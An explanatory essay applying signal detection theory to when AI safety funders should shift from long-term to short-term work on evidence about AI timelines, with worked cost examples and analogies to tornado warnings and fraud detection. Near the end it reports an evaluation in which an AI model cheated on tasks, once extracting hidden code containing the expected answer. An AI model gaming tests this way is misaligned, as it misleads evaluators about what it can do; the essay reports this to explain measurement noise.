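# Signal detection theory and the threshold for acting on AI timeline evidence

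## The decision to change strategy, and the two ways to get it wrong

Signal detection theory uses mathematics and psychology to study yes-or-no decisions based on noisy evidence, such as whether a blip on a radar screen is an aircraft or a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. It gives a rule for how strong the evidence must be to justify saying yes, based on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. People and organisations working on AI safety face such a decision when they judge whether the signs that advanced AI is near are strong enough to justify changing what they work on. Their field tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

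Nobody seems to have published an application of signal detection theory to exactly this decision. The closest work is a signal detection model of AI regulation and some models of how to spend money when the arrival date of advanced AI is uncertain. The formulas are standard, but the AI numbers used in them are illustrative unless a named author supplies them.

### Timelines and pivots

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI of a stated level of capability will arrive. People often reduce a timeline to one year, usually the median, but what matters most for planning is how much probability falls before a particular date. For a given capability and date, either the capability arrives by the date (the short-timelines state, S) or it arrives later or never (the longer-timelines state, N).

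A pivot shifts people, money or attention from work that produces results late to work that produces results soon. Funding a doctorate takes four or five years to produce an independent researcher, and longer to produce one who can run a group. Basic theory about how to give a machine the right goals is similarly slow. Testing this year's models for dangerous abilities produces results within months, and tightening a laboratory's security against thieves takes effect as quickly. A grant-maker who cuts doctoral scholarships to fund model testing has pivoted.

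In S, a funder who keeps paying for scholarships makes a mistake called a miss, because a student who graduates two years after the critical systems arrive has done little to make them safe. In N, a funder who cuts the scholarships makes a mistake called a false alarm, and some years later finds the field short of senior people it could have trained. The correct choices are to pivot in S, called a hit, and to keep the current strategy in N, called a correct rejection.

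In March 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asked, "What if we're right about AI timelines? What if we're wrong?" He wrote in *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025) that until then he had pushed only for "no regret" actions, which help on any timeline, such as building up independent organisations that measure and test AI models and getting governments to monitor what AI does to the economy. But he had begun to worry that powerful AI might come at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and he thought these actions would almost certainly not be enough if it did.

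The actions that might be enough are ones Clark would regret if timelines turned out to be long. He gave three examples. Laboratories could adopt security so strict that working there becomes unpleasant, which on long timelines slows progress and may lead them to drop the measures later. Governments could require outside testing before a model's release, at the risk of a backlash like the one Clark saw in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. People like him could dramatise particular misuses of AI to get policymakers' attention, but if those misuses don't appear, policymakers may not listen the next time.

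Clark's policy bets are broader than a shift in a research portfolio, but they have the same structure. A no-regret action has nearly the same value in S and N, so evidence about timelines cannot change the case for it, and only actions we might regret need a threshold.

One reasonable objection to worrying about this at all is that work so fragile that every new forecast overturns it was probably a poor choice to begin with. That seems right for most small shifts in forecasts. The objection is weaker for a choice between ten-year and three-year research, because the funder is paying partly for when the results arrive. Another complaint is that Clark treats the two errors unevenly, with several paragraphs on the consequences of a false alarm and about one sentence on those of a miss. He also leaves open which of the three bets he would take.

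### The missing fire alarm

The best-known essay about the miss came eight years earlier. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, argued that there would be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. About 75 per cent of students who were alone reported the smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even as the smoke made them cough.

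Yudkowsky thought that people in a group fear looking foolish and mistake that fear for doubt about the fire. An alarm is weak evidence of a fire, but it makes leaving socially safe because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no event in AI to have that effect before AGI arrived, since people could still argue about what each advance meant. Even experts close to a breakthrough often cannot see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky therefore thought that anyone who waited for an unmistakable sign before starting work would start too late.

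Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, agreed with about half of this, but she doubted that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described (Grace 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by calm actors stayed seated even though an alarm was ringing too. She argued that concern about a danger usually builds gradually. Somebody smells something, somebody else goes to look, and a few people risk embarrassment, which makes it easier for the rest. She pointed to the ozone hole, where a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have set off national bans on the responsible chemicals, but only after smaller groups had raised the worry and investigated it. Her historical cases are quick sketches (she credits the ozone one to a brief look at Wikipedia), so they show that gradual concern can work but are weak evidence of how often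 it works in time. She advised reading the evidence as it comes and correcting for the pull towards nonchalance. If someone's best guess had been to do nothing about AGI, she thought the mere absence of an alarm was no reason to start acting.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms freeing the groupstruck*, replied that alarms could be rare for most risks and that their rarity could also be bad, because without them a group never reaches the point where everyone knows that everyone else knows about the risk. Events since 2017 partly support each side. According to the explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI systems have passed benchmarks that some people had proposed as alarms, and few observers took this as a sign that AGI was imminent. It also says that ChatGPT's release raised public awareness and that much more attention to AI safety followed, which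 looks more like the gradual build-up Grace describes.

Yudkowsky's essay makes two separate claims. The first is that the world looks much the same to an observer whether AGI is two years away or thirty. The second is that observers hold out for more proof than the stakes warrant because they do not want to look scared. If the first claim is right, waiting for better evidence gains very little. The second calls for a lower bar for acting on the evidence already there. Grace disagrees mostly with the first. Signal detection theory represents each claim with a separate quantity.

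### Where the theory came from

According to the Association for Psychological Science's profile *John Swets*, Swets, one of the founders of signal detection theory, borrowed the idea from radar experts of the Second World War. Acoustics Today (2021) starts with the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector. The two accounts are compatible, since radar supplied the problem of picking a few real echoes out of random noise, and much of the method came from statistical decision theory, in particular Abraham Wald's books of 1947 and 1950. Peterson, Birdsall and a colleague named Fox set out the theory in 1954.

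Psychologists took up signal detection theory at once because they were trying to explain how people report faint lights. How often a person reports one depends on the light and the eye, but also on what the person expects and what a right or wrong answer is worth. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) studied how people detect a light against an evenly lit background. In *The human use of information* (1954), they reported two experiments in which observers tended towards the behaviour that maximises expected gain. *Signal detection theory and psychophysics* (Green and Swets, 1966) combined the mathematics and the experiments and became the standard text.

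The central step was to separate how good the evidence is from how willing the observer is to say yes. Someone who reports every faint flicker may have sharp eyes or may simply say yes a lot. To tell which, we need to count their false alarms as well as their correct detections.

### Two bell curves

Suppose an observer can reduce all the evidence to a single number, with higher numbers pointing more strongly to S. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy uses the example of a foggy night when a sound like footsteps, a vague outline and a trace of perfume give you the impression that someone is walking towards you. The number varies between occasions even when the facts are the same, because the fog and your senses both vary. In the standard model, the numbers follow one bell curve when nobody is there and another, equally wide but further to the right, when somebody is.

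```
                      NNNNN   SSSSS
                    NN     NxS     SS
                  NN      SS NN      SS
                 N       S     N       S
                N       S       N       S
              NN      SS         NN      SS
             N       S             N       S
           NN      SS               NN      SS
         NN      SS                   NN      SS
     NNNN    SSSS                       NNNN    SSSS
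------------------------+-------+------------------------
                        0       1
   weaker evidence                      stronger evidence
```

The left-hand curve shows how probable each reading is in N, and the right-hand curve shows the same for S. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". In the picture it is 1, so the curves overlap a lot, and about 16 per cent of readings in N are at least as strong as the average reading in S.

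A reading's likelihood ratio is the height of the S curve at that reading divided by the height of the N curve. This is how many times more probable the reading is in S than in N. The curves cross at 0.5, where the ratio is 1 and the reading favours neither state. At a reading of 2, the ratio is about 4.5.

The likelihood ratio describes only the evidence. The probability of S after seeing the evidence also depends on the base rate, which is the probability of S before counting that evidence. A timeline forecaster whose base rate already reflects last month's benchmark results would count them twice by including them in the likelihood ratio too.

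The criterion is the strength of evidence above which the observer says yes or, for timelines, changes strategy. With the criterion at 1 in the picture, the observer catches half of the S cases and raises false alarms in 16 per cent of the N cases. Lowering it to 0 raises hits to 84 per cent and false alarms to 50 per cent. The evidence is equally good in both cases, and only a larger d′ gives more hits with no more false alarms. Two people can therefore read the same evidence about AI equally well and still disagree about whether to change strategy, if they differ over the base rate or how bad each mistake would be.

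In Landy's example of airport baggage screening, the base rate and the consequences of errors favor different criteria. Very few suitcases contain a bomb, which argues for a high criterion. But a false alarm means a search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss may mean an explosion on a plane, which argues for a low one. Many people in AI safety see short timelines similarly, as fairly unlikely but very harmful to miss. A baggage screener sees thousands of bags and can learn what the two curves look like, but advanced AI arrives only once, so a funder has to estimate the curves by judgement.

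### A running example

A funder of AI safety research can keep a portfolio of projects that produce results in about ten years or move the money to projects that produce results in about three. S means that by the end of 2029 AI systems do all AI research, with no need for human researchers. The end of 2029 is a little over three years from October 2026, so if S is true, the three-year projects would finish just in time and the ten-year projects about seven years too late.

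All the numbers are illustrative. The base rate of S is 0.2, and d′ is 1, as in the picture. The payoff matrix, the table of what each of the four outcomes is worth, appears here as costs:

| | S: full automation of AI research by the end of 2029 | N: no full automation by then |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot to three-year projects | Hit: 0 | False alarm: 1 |
| Keep the ten-year projects | Miss: 4 | Correct rejection: 0 |

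Each cost is the extra loss compared with the right choice in the same state. The table includes only the part of the outcome that the funder's choice changes, so S may be a dangerous world whatever the funder does, even though its column contains a zero. The cost ratio, which is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, is 4 here. The unit is arbitrary, so doubling every cost would not change the best criterion.

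## How costs and base rates set the threshold

The funder in the running example has some evidence about S and must choose between the three-year and the ten-year projects. Either choice could turn out wrong, so in signal detection theory the funder compares their expected costs. The expected cost of a choice is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability.

Let p be the funder's probability of S after seeing the evidence. Pivoting costs nothing in S and 1 in N, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Keeping the ten-year projects costs 4 in S and nothing in N, so its expected cost is 4p. If p is 0.3, the expected cost is 0.7 for pivoting and 1.2 for keeping the projects, so the funder should pivot even though S is less likely than N.

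### From expected cost to a rule

For any pair of costs, pivoting is the better choice when

```
p × (extra cost of a miss)  >  (1 − p) × (extra cost of a false alarm)
```

Dividing both sides by 1 − p and by the extra cost of a miss gives

```
p / (1 − p)  >  (extra cost of a false alarm) / (extra cost of a miss)
```

The left-hand side is the odds of S, so a probability of 0.2 becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The right-hand side uses extra costs, like those in the running example's table.

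The evidence comes in through Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For odds it is a single multiplication:

```
odds of S after the evidence  =  likelihood ratio × odds of S before it
```

A base rate of 0.2 means that the odds beforehand are 0.25. A reading of 2 on the evidence scale has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, so the odds afterwards are about 1.1 and the probability of S is about 53 per cent. Putting this multiplication into the inequality above, and moving the base rate to the right-hand side, gives the rule in its usual form:

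```
likelihood ratio  >  β*

β*  =  [P(N) / P(S)] × [extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a miss]
```

P(S) is the base rate and P(N) is 1 minus the base rate. β* is how strongly the evidence must favour S before a pivot is worthwhile.

In the running example β* is (0.8 / 0.2) × (1 / 4), which is 1. S has a base rate of 20 per cent, so it is four times less likely than N. If the two errors were equally bad, acting would require evidence at least four times more probable in S than in N. But a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, which cancels the effect of the base rate, so any evidence that favours S is enough. Whether weak evidence justifies acting therefore depends on how unlikely short timelines were to start with, as well as on how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm.

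Landy builds up to this rule from two simpler ones. An observer who thinks both errors are equally bad should choose whichever state is more probable given the evidence. If the two states were also equally likely beforehand, the observer should choose whichever state makes the evidence more probable. The funder in the running example ends up using this last rule, even though it doesn't consider the errors equally bad and the states weren't equally likely beforehand.

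The rule needs both extra costs to be positive. Elkan (2001) calls these requirements the "reasonableness" conditions in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a paper on how computer programs should classify things when errors differ in cost. If either condition fails, one choice is at least as good as the other in both states, so no evidence can make the other choice better. Clark's no-regret actions are roughly choices of this kind.

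### The criterion on the evidence scale

Nothing so far depends on bell curves. With the two equal bell curves of the standard model, N centred on 0 and S centred on d′, both with a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio at a reading x is

```
exp(−(x − d′)²/2) / exp(−x²/2)  =  exp(d′x − d′²/2)
```

where exp means the number e raised to the power in brackets. This ratio rises steadily with x, so demanding a minimum likelihood ratio amounts to demanding a minimum reading. To find that reading, set the ratio equal to β*, take natural logarithms and solve for x:

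```
x*  =  d′/2 + ln(β*)/d′
```

Here x* is the best criterion, measured from the mean of N. The first term, d′/2, is the point halfway between the two means, where the curves cross. The second term raises the criterion when β* is above 1 and lowers it when β* is below 1. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the shifts from the base rate and the costs add, as Landy notes. With d′ at 1, the base rate of 0.2 raises the criterion by 1.39 and the cost ratio of 4 lowers it by 1.39, which leaves it at 0.5.

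Dividing by d′ makes the criterion more sensitive to the base rate and the costs when the evidence is weaker. If d′ were 0.5, the same base rate would raise the criterion by 2.77, and almost no reading would exceed it in either state.

The formula for x* fails if the curves have different widths. In one of Landy's examples, readings vary three times as much in S as in N. The curves then cross twice, and the best rule has two criteria, because a very low reading also points to S. Something similar might happen with timelines if laboratories close to a breakthrough stopped publishing, since unusual silence would then be a sign of S. The β* rule would still hold, but a higher reading would not always be stronger evidence for S.

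### Solving the running example

With the criterion at 0.5, the funder pivots in 69 per cent of S cases and 31 per cent of N cases. It may help to picture 1,000 funders in the same position, 200 of them in S and 800 in N:

| | S (200 funders) | N (800 funders) |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot | 138 hits | 247 false alarms |
| Keep the ten-year projects | 62 misses | 553 correct rejections |

Each miss costs 4 and each false alarm costs 1, so the two kinds of error happen to have the same total cost, about 247 each, or 0.49 per funder combined. A funder who ignored the evidence and always pivoted would have an average cost of 0.80, because N has a probability of 0.8 and a false alarm costs 1. A funder who never pivoted would also average 0.80, because S has a probability of 0.2 and a miss costs 4.

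Of the 385 funders who pivot, 247 are in N, so about 64 per cent of pivots under the best possible rule are false alarms. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of N cases in which a funder pivots, is 31 per cent. The share of pivots that are false alarms is higher because N cases outnumber the others four to one.

With evidence of this quality, the only way to reduce the 64 per cent of pivots that are false alarms is to raise the criterion and miss more S cases. A board of trustees looking back at a series of such pivots would probably call the strategy a bad one, but a higher criterion can be worse. If the funders wait for a reading of 1.89, at which S is as likely as N, only 39 per cent of pivots are false alarms. The change removes 223 false alarms, which saves 223, and adds 101 misses, which cost 403, so the average cost rises from 0.49 to 0.67.

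A reading of exactly 0.5 is equally probable in both states, so it leaves the probability of S at 20 per cent. A funder who pivots on that reading will be wrong four times out of five, but a correct pivot saves four times as much as a wrong one wastes. The expected gain and loss are equal, so the funder should be indifferent at 0.5, which makes it the correct threshold. Any stronger reading favours pivoting.

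The threshold also applies to a funder who makes this choice only once, because the 1,000 funders merely illustrate the probabilities. Such a funder may still worry about dismantling a good scholarship programme for nothing, but that worry is about the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm would also lose the funder its staff, or its credibility for the next warning, including those losses in the cost raises β* by the right amount. Setting a separate limit on the share of pivots that may turn out wrong would count the same worry twice.

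### Changing the cost ratio

The next table varies the cost of a miss, with the base rate fixed at 0.2, d′ at 1 and the cost of a false alarm at 1.

| Cost ratio | β* | Criterion x* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms as share of pivots | Expected cost | Cost of the better fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.89 | 19% | 3% | 39% | 0.19 | 0.20 (never pivot) |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 69% | 31% | 64% | 0.49 | 0.80 (either) |
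| 10 | 0.4 | −0.42 | 92% | 66% | 74% | 0.69 | 0.80 (always pivot) |

At a ratio of 10, the funder should pivot even on evidence that mildly favours N. At a ratio of 1, the funder should pivot only on strong evidence, and will then miss four-fifths of the S cases. The last two columns show that the evidence saves 0.31 at a ratio of 4, 0.11 at a ratio of 10 and only about 0.01 at a ratio of 1, where never pivoting is almost as good as the best rule. Evidence helps most when the funder would otherwise find the two choices about equally good.

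All three rules use evidence of the same quality, so they lie on one ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves. In this picture of the curve for d′ = 1, points A, B and C mark cost ratios of 1, 4 and 10.

```
hit rate
1.0 |                               /          *********
    |                            /     ********
    |                          / *****C
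    |                       /****
    |                     ***
    |                  ***
    |               B**
    |             **
    |           **
    |        /**
0.5 |      / *
    |   /  **
    | /   *
    |    *
    |   *
    |  *
    | A
    | *
    |*
    |*
0   +---------------------------------------------------
     0                       0.5                       1
                     false-alarm rate
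```

The slanting strokes are part of a straight line that touches the curve at B. Every point on that line has the same expected cost. In the running example, one more percentage point of false alarms raises the expected cost by 0.008 (a probability of 0.8 × a cost of 1 × 0.01), and one more percentage point of hits lowers it by 0.008 (0.2 × 4 × 0.01). These changes cancel, so lines of equal cost have a slope of 1. For other costs and base rates, the slope is β*.

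Lines nearer the top left corner have lower costs, because they combine more hits with fewer false alarms. The funder does best on the highest line that still reaches the curve, which is a tangent to it. This tangent meets the left-hand edge at 0.38, so a funder with no false alarms and a hit rate of 38 per cent would have the same cost, 0.49.

The tangent is another form of the β* rule. Lowering the criterion slightly adds a thin strip under the S curve to the hit rate and an equally wide strip under the N curve to the false-alarm rate. The slope of the ROC curve at that criterion is therefore the height of the S curve divided by the height of the N curve, which is the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio equals β* where the tangent touches the ROC curve. The slope falls from 4 at A to 0.4 at C.

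Tornado warnings are a real case with numbers close to these. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, analysed 31 years of American warnings with the same equal-width bell curves. They estimated d′ at 1 to 1.35 for 2008 to 2011, when about three-quarters of warnings were false alarms. They assumed a base rate of 0.1, meaning that one in ten of the storms forecasters seriously considered produced a tornado. They call that figure arbitrary, although earlier work suggested it was unlikely to be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.2.

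After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, there were calls for fewer false alarms. From 2012 forecasters warned in advance of only about half of all tornadoes, down from roughly two-thirds, and false alarms also fell. Plotted by year, the detection and false alarm rates moved down a single ROC curve. Brooks and Correia conclude that the evidence was as good as before but the threshold for issuing a warning had risen. Advance warnings fell most for the weakest tornadoes, which presumably do the least harm when missed.

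They knew of no work that estimated what the two errors cost. But the formula for β* can be solved for the cost ratio that would make a given threshold the best one. With their base rate and a d′ of 1.2, warning of two-thirds of tornadoes is best if a miss costs about seven times as much as a false alarm, and warning of half is best if it costs a little over four times as much. Both ratios depend on the arbitrary base rate, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

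The weather service still faces this trade-off. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, found that the service had met its false-alarm goal in nine of the previous twelve years but had consistently missed its detection goal. We would expect this pattern if the two goals together describe a point above the curve. In that case, the service could meet either goal by moving its threshold, but it would need better evidence to meet both.

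### The same rule as a probability

A funder rarely sees a reading on a tidy scale. More often somebody hands over a forecast, such as a 25 per cent chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2029. For that purpose it is easier to state the rule as a probability threshold, as cost-sensitive classification does. The form that Elkan uses reduces, when correct choices cost nothing, to

```
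pivot when p  >  p*

p*  =  (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)
```

In the running example, p* is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. The p* rule always recommends the same action as the β* rule. By Bayes' rule, the odds of S after the evidence equal the likelihood ratio times P(S)/P(N), so the likelihood ratio exceeds β* exactly when those odds exceed F / M, where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. If the odds p / (1 − p) exceed F / M, then pM > F − pF, so p(F + M) > F, and p > F / (F + M), which is p*. Each step also works in reverse.

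At a cost ratio of 10, the criterion of −0.42 has a likelihood ratio of 0.4. Multiplying this by the base-rate odds of 0.25 gives odds of 0.1, which is a probability of 1/11 (about 9 per cent) and matches 1 / (1 + 10).

Only the cost ratio affects p*. A ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50 per cent, a ratio of 4 gives 20 per cent, and a ratio of 99 gives 1 per cent. Someone who would change strategy once the probability of short timelines reached 25 per cent is implicitly treating a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm.

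The same rule is common wherever errors differ in cost. One of Elkan's examples is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves the payment, it loses the full amount when the payment is fraudulent and earns 2 per cent when it is honest. For a $1,000 payment, the extra cost of approving a fraud is $1,020 and the extra cost of refusing an honest customer is $40, so the bank should refuse once the probability of fraud passes about 4 per cent. For a $10 payment, the threshold is about 40 per cent. The bank will refuse many large payments it believes are honest, for the same reason that the funder will make many pivots that turn out to be false alarms.

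In medicine, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed a threshold of this form in 1975. Under their rule, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds H/(H + B), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of testing, which replaces the single threshold with two. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between.

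Elkan also warns against cost tables that mix money lost with money not earned, a warning that seems at first to apply to the running example's table. His example is a set of German credit data whose table assigns a bank a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. He argues that the two entries for refusing a customer, 1 and 0, must be equal, because refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the customer would have repaid.

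The complaint is fair, because adding up the table's entries over many customers gives the wrong total, but it does not change the threshold. Measured from a single baseline, refusing costs 0 in both cases, lending to a defaulter costs 5 and lending to a good customer costs −1. The differences within each column are still 5 and 1, so the bank should still refuse when the probability of default exceeds one-sixth. The running example's table has the same form, so its threshold of 0.2 is sound. However, its expected cost of 0.49 measures only the shortfall against a funder who knew the true state, not how badly things go overall.

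### Counting the base rate twice

The β* rule contains the base rate, but the p* rule does not need it because p already includes it. The two rules are therefore easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to serious errors.

Suppose a forecaster starts from the base rate of 0.2 and gets a reading of 1, which is about 1.65 times more probable in S than in N. The forecaster reports a probability of 29 per cent, which is above the 20 per cent threshold, so the funder should pivot. But suppose the funder instead compares the forecast's odds of 0.41 with the β* of 1. This counts the base rate twice, because both figures already include it. The odds are well below β*, so the funder wrongly keeps the ten-year projects.

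This funder has used the base rate twice, once in the forecast and once in β*, which has the same effect as using a base rate of about 6 per cent once. The funder will pivot only when a forecast passes 50 per cent, which corresponds to the criterion of 1.89. The hit rate drops from 69 to 19 per cent, and the expected cost rises from 0.49 to 0.67. The mistake sounds prudent when the funder says, "They say 29 per cent, but these things rarely happen, so I'd want to see something much stronger." That may be a good reason to doubt the forecast if the forecaster ignored the base rate, but if the forecaster has already allowed for it, the funder is counting it twice.

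Leaving out the base rate is the opposite error. A funder might hear that the latest benchmark results are twice as likely in S as in N and conclude that S is now 67 per cent likely. That would be right if the base rate were 50 per cent, but with a base rate of 20 per cent the probability is 33 per cent. A funder who always reasoned like this would pivot at any reading above −0.89, which occurs in 81 per cent of N cases. In the running example, the expected cost is again 0.67.

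When a forecaster and a funder start from different base rates, the funder can replace one with the other without redoing the forecast. Elkan proves a formula for this, meant for a classifier that learned from one mix of cases and then has to work on another. It is simplest in odds:

```
new odds of S  =  old odds of S × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)
```

A forecaster who moves from 30 to 40 per cent has raised their odds from 0.43 to 0.67, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. A funder whose base rate is 20 per cent should then move to 28 per cent. Elkan assumes that only the base rate differs, so the forecaster and funder must agree on how probable the evidence is in each state. They must also mean the same thing by S. The forecaster also has to state their starting probability, which people who publish timelines often don't do.

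### Uncalibrated probabilities

Using a probability threshold also requires the forecaster to be calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. If those events happen only 10 per cent of the time, someone using a 20 per cent threshold will act when the chance is really about 10 per cent.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) examines a related problem, in which a language model makes a prediction and must either act on it or pass the decision to a person. Passing it on always takes some of the person's effort, but acting on a wrong prediction is worse. If an error is four times as bad as using that effort, the model should act only when it is at least 75 per cent sure that its prediction is right.

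That means passing the decision on when the chance of error exceeds 25 per cent, rather than the 20 per cent in the running example. The threshold is higher because the effort of passing a decision on is spent even when the prediction was wrong. Acting on a wrong prediction therefore costs only 3 more than passing it on, while passing on a right one costs 1 more than acting. The formula for p* must use these extra costs, so it gives 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 per cent.

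Their theorem concerns a model whose probabilities are all too high or all too low by a fixed amount. The bias shifts the model's effective threshold by the same amount, and the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. The bias leads to the wrong choice in every case between the right threshold and the shifted one, and the wrong choice costs more the further a case lies from the right threshold. A larger bias therefore adds more wrong choices, and the added ones have the highest costs.

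The same argument applies to the funder, whose threshold is 20 per cent. If forecasts of S are 10 points too high, the funder pivots whenever the true probability is above 10 per cent, and the expected cost rises from 0.49 to 0.57. If the forecasts are 10 points too low, the expected cost is 0.53. If they are 20 points too high, every forecast passes the threshold, so the funder always pivots and the expected cost is 0.80, the same as with no evidence.

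Real miscalibration can vary from one condition to another instead of being a fixed bias. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 per cent of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80 per cent against a true 78 per cent, but in individual conditions its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. A good average record is therefore weak evidence that any particular forecast is reliable. The problem is worse for AI timelines, because we have to judge a forecaster's calibration from other questions.

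Where there are many past cases, the usual remedy is to correct the probabilities before applying the threshold. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) did this for alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. They set the cost of a missed attack at ten times that of a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9 per cent, and compared this with fixed thresholds of 50 and 70 per cent. In simulations without human analysts, the cost-based threshold reduced losses by orders of magnitude. This was to be expected, since they scored the thresholds with the same costs they had used to derive the 9 per cent figure.

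One safeguard in their design shows how easy it is to go back to treating 50 per cent as the point where decisions are hardest. It escalates any alert with a corrected probability between 45 and 55 per cent, even if that is below the threshold. Since the threshold is 9 per cent, no such alert can fall below it, and the safeguard has no effect. An alert at 50 per cent may well be false, but it is easy to decide to escalate it, and the hard decisions are at 8 or 10 per cent. Likewise, in the running example, a funder who thinks S is as likely as not has an easy choice, and the funder who should look hardest at the evidence is the one whose forecast is close to 20 per cent.

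A funder who suspects a steady bias can correct the forecast or move the threshold, but should not do both. Suppose the funder thinks colleagues understate S by 10 points because they don't want to look alarmed, the pressure towards nonchalance that Grace described. Adding 10 points to their forecasts and keeping the threshold at 20 per cent has the same effect as leaving the forecasts alone and pivoting at 10 per cent. A funder who did both would pivot even when colleagues forecast zero, because the corrected forecast would meet the lowered threshold of 10 per cent.

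## How well the evidence tells short timelines from long ones

In the running example, a reading of 2 has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 because the two bell curves are one standard deviation apart. Real evidence about timelines, such as a benchmark score or a company's account of how it does its research, doesn't come with such curves. To find its likelihood ratio, a funder has to estimate how probable the evidence would be by now in S and in N.

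N includes worlds in which AI systems take over all AI research in the spring of 2030, or in 2034. In the autumn of 2026 those worlds look much like S, with benchmark scores climbing, enormous spending, and researchers handing more of their work to machines every month. Even a dramatic sign has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if it appears in nearly all of these worlds and in S. People often skip the estimate for N, or picture N only as a world where AI progress has stalled.

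### Why a striking result can be weak evidence

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through the same problem for safety tests that try to get harmful output from an AI model. Testers usually report how often their attacks succeed. But suppose an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against an unsafe model and 85 per cent of the time against an acceptable one. Success is then only 1.06 times as likely with the unsafe model, so the testers learn almost nothing from it.

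Kaur focuses mainly on failed attacks because laboratories cite them as evidence of safety. If an attack has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10 per cent chance against an acceptable one, a single failure is nine times as probable with the acceptable model. If the chances are 90 and 85 per cent, even five independent failures are only 7.6 times as probable. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, not measurements, but the arithmetic holds for any kind of evidence.

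Suppose that by late 2026 an AI model has passed a famous exam in 90 per cent of S worlds and 85 per cent of N worlds. If a model passes, the probability of S rises from 20 to 21 per cent, whereas it would fall to 14 per cent if no model had passed. A milestone that nearly everyone expects therefore gives much reason to change one's mind only if it fails to arrive.

Bayes' rule also sets a limit on how far an expected result can move anyone. The probability of S after the evidence is the base rate, times the probability of the evidence in S, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The probability of the evidence in S cannot exceed 1, so

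```
P(S after the evidence)  ≤  base rate / probability of the evidence beforehand
```

A forecaster starts with a base rate of 0.2 for short timelines and gives an 80 per cent chance to "the trend will continue this year". If the trend does continue, the forecaster can raise the probability of short timelines to at most 25 per cent. A result the forecaster gave only a 10 per cent chance could raise it as high as 100 per cent. But a surprising result can still be weak evidence, because an event with a 5 per cent chance if timelines are short and a 4 per cent chance if they are long has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25.

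### Task horizons

The best-known indicator comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that METR would expect the model to complete half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the arrival of very capable AI, called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

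Horizons have recently doubled about every four months. Growth that fast is more probable in S than in N, but it would also occur in many N worlds. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* estimates that, if recent trends hold, AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. Under a decade could mean 2029 or 2034, so a funder who accepts the estimate still doesn't know whether S or N is true.

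The measurement can also be very uncertain. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, the estimated horizon was 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400). When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

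The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months each. Noise like this lowers d′, because it widens both bell curves without moving them apart:

```
d′  =  difference between the averages / √(spread² + noise²)
```

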